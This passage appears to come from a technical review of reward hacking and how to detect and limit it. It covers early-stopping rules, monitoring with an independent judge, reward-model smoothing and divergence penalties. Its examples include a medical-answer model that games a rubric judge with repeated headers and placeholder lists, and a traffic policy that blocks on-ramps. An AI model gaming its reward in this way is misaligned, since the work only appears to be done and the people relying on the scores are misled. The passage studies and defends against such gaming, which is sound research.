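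If $\theta$ is an upper limit on the error, no step before the stop lowers the true return. With steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never rises during training. For any training method with this property, the stopped policy has the highest worst-case true return of all the policies on the path. Other methods may stop too soon under the rule, but they keep the first guarantee.

The guarantees don't ensure a good policy. The best policy in the example always lifts the block and never touches the stack, for a true return of 2, and the path never goes near it. Stopping also gives up true return when the proxy is better than feared. If the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping at the edge would have lost the last 0.25.

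The rule mainly requires the limit $\theta$. If $\theta$ is too low, the true return can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of reward-training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. One also has to estimate the occupancy measures by running the policy, which can be slow and noisy. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't directly cover an adversarial reward, whose direction changes with every discriminator update.

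### How often the true return fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems: grids, a walk along a cliff, trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

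The experiments also differed from ordinary training runs. The researchers solved each problem repeatedly, each time making the policy less random and optimizing it more strongly for the proxy. They expect gradient-based training to follow a roughly similar path, but the experiments used no neural networks.

The stopping rule eliminated every fall, but it also lost some of the true return. The average loss ranged from 10% on the random networks to 44% on the cliff. Losses varied widely, and half of the runs on the random networks lost about 0.1% or less. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule probably did better in these tests than it would in practice, because the researchers knew both rewards and could calculate the angle between them. A user with only a rough upper limit on that angle would have to stop earlier.

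Karwowski and colleagues also propose collecting more information about the true reward when training stops, then resuming with a better proxy and a smaller $\theta$. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the proxy's error eventually shrinks to zero.

### Watching an independent score

Measuring quality separately at regular intervals is more practical for a large model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. The reward was based on a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, with a cheap language model judging which ones an answer met. Every 20 steps, the researchers had both this judge and a stronger one grade answers to 1,000 medical prompts from outside the training data. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which makes it too expensive to use for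 every training answer.

The training judge and the stronger judge scored the same prompts, and both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% late in the run and did not reflect the decline.

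A judge that is always too strict would lower the whole curve without making it rise and then fall, but errors that depend on the style of the answers could produce that shape. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers to the same question face the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The stronger judge's scores, with about half of the criteria left out, were:

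| Training questions | Method | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | Half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | Half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria and 16.4 points with half of them. Keeping the model from around step 200 would have helped more than dropping criteria did, though finding that model requires the expensive judge. The best score from 30 checks on the same prompts is also partly luck, so the chosen model needs a final test on new prompts.

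The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators for stopping training before performance collapses. One such indicator works without a second judge and comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). In this paper, Miao, Ding and colleagues record where the starting model's answers lie in their reward model's internal representation. During policy training, they measure how far each new answer is from these points, taking the shape of the distribution into account. If the points follow a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary answers should lie beyond a certain distance. A growing share beyond it is a warning, because answers that exploited the reward were consistently outliers in the tests. But the measure detects any unfamiliar answer, good or bad, so it suits a model that starts out competent. If a robot started out on the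 ground, the measure would flag getting up as an outlier.

A simpler option is to reuse a training length that worked before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this with rewards corrected using feedback. In a simulated blood-glucose task, performance got worse when a new policy trained for many more steps than were used during the correction, but longer training helped in a pandemic simulation. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the correction.

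Choosing the best of several generated answers also requires deciding when to stop, since generating more answers optimizes the imperfect reward more strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true reward has at most one peak as this optimization increases. Finding the peak still requires a sample of true rewards for calibration.

### Stopping the reward's training instead

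Zhang and colleagues instead stopped training the reward model after 500 or 1,000 steps. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains why stopping early can help when a reward model learns from comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers.

Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option wins that single comparison with probability $1/(1+e) = 0.27$. If it does, this comparison contributes

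$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_1 - r_3}\big)$$

to the loss, which keeps falling as $r_3$ rises above $r_1$. Maximum likelihood, which fits the data as closely as possible, therefore gives the third option an infinitely higher score than the first. A policy that picks the highest score then gets a true reward of 0.

Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which, with a probability of at least 0.09, the fitted reward has an arbitrarily large error on new comparisons. With the same probability, a policy that maximises the fitted reward misses the best option. In their construction, the rare pair appears exactly once with a probability of about 0.37, and the wrong option then wins with a probability of 0.27, so the probability of both is about 0.10.

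After a single gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, these balances would typically be about +461 for the first option, −462 for the second and +1 for the third, so the first option correctly ranks highest. Further training fits the common pair well before the rare pair makes the ranking wrong. With gradient descent on the average loss at a learning rate of 1, the gap between the first two scores is within about 1% of its correct value after ten steps, while the third option overtakes the first only after about 600.

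Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each comparison starts with a label $y$ of 1 or 0 for which option won. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces the label with

$$(1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\hat{p},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's current estimate that the labelled option wins. If the third option won its only comparison but the model gives it a 40% chance, a $\beta$ of 0.7 lowers the label from 1 to 0.58. The pressure to raise its score then mostly disappears. For common pairs, the model learns the true frequencies before the labels have moved much.

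Even with smoothing, one must still choose how long to train. In the idealised version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, training settles only when every option has the same score, so very long training would erase even well-supported differences. Their guarantee covers only training that ends before the labels of common pairs have changed much.

They also tested smoothing on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using a larger reward model to supply the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the error with smoothing fell and then levelled off. For each method, the researchers then trained a policy on the reward model with the lowest error on held-out comparisons. With the ordinary reward model, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand policy steps, but with smoothing it kept rising. Stopping reward training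 when the held-out error was lowest was therefore not enough to make long policy training safe.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of stopping, one can train the policy indefinitely but penalise it for moving into situations where the reward is untested. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy.

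In one traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation could not reveal the problem.

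To limit such behaviour, the method measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ has moved from the reference policy's $\mu_0$ with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0}\right] - 1.$$

Let $a$ be the improvement in proxy return over the reference policy and $b$ the improvement in true return, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. One can split the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward plus an unrelated part of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Changing the policy can raise the average of the unrelated part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. It follows that

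$$b \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(a - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true return must have improved. The method therefore trains the policy on the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy.

If the starting policy is the reference for the robot with two decisions, the correlation is 0.62 and $\lambda$ is about 1.30. The penalised objective is highest when the robot always lifts the block and touches the stack 82% of the time. The true return is then 1.18, slightly less than at the edge where the stopping rule ends but more than at the corner.

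To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The loss is essentially the one in GAIL, but here the discriminator supplies a penalty on top of a separate reward. They compared policies trained on the proxy with and without this penalty in five tasks:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
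|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The numbers are true returns, so higher is better. The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks, but in pandemic control it achieved little of the possible improvement.

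Penalising changes in the probabilities of individual actions, as is common with language models, worked less well in the tasks with many steps. In the glucose task, a slightly lower insulin dose at each step looks like a small change, but over time it can move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure captures this difference because it includes the resulting states.

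The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each task, shown in the table. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also found that the discriminator had received too few updates to estimate the divergence well, so policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. More discriminator training reduced these visits. Too little discriminator training therefore weakens the protection in this method, although too much can make the reward useless in adversarial imitation.

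Liu and colleagues train the policy for the worst reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. This gave better worst-case returns, and they chose $r$ without using the true reward. But they acknowledge having no principled way to set $r$, and the values they selected ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks. If the real correlation is lower than $r$, the worst-case guarantee fails.

### A policy that starts at a false peak

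If a robot were lying on the ground at a false peak, Karwowski and colleagues' rule would end training immediately, because no small step raises the learned return. The robot would still be on the ground, although the rule's guarantee would hold because no step had lowered the true return.

The space of occupancy measures has no false peaks, because return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a linear function on a polytope has no local maximum that isn't also global. In the earlier example of an overfitted video reward, lying down earned 1,500 per episode and running earned 2,000. A policy that ran in 1% of episodes and lay down in the rest would earn 1,505, so return rises steadily along the straight path from lying down to running. A robot that has never run cannot take that path, because small changes to its network's weights only make it stagger. The trap depends on both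 the reward and what the policy can reach in small steps, but the theory of stopping leaves out what the policy can reach.

A penalty for diverging from the reference policy can make a false reward peak harder to escape. If the reference policy only ever makes the agent lie on the ground, the divergence is infinite for any policy that makes it run. The penalty therefore needs a reference policy that already produces some good behaviour, such as one cloned from the demonstrations.

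A policy can also stall at a point that is not quite a peak, such as the mediocre output that Shang and colleagues describe. A bad output can also stall the policy if the learned reward wrongly rates it as middling, and ending training then would keep the bad output. The stopping rule can be too cautious during a stall. In a version of their example with three outputs, worth 1, 0.8 and −1, moving from the mediocre output to the best one raises the return by only 0.14 per unit of distance. The rule would allow this move only if the user knew the proxy to be within about 5° of the true reward.

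Changing the reward can help where changing the training length does not. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints on each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, partial credit (half the reward for each constraint) could lead it to learn only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward for meeting both could teach it both. With some other pairs, the all-or-nothing reward failed and partial credit worked, so the initial success rates alone don't determine which reward to use.
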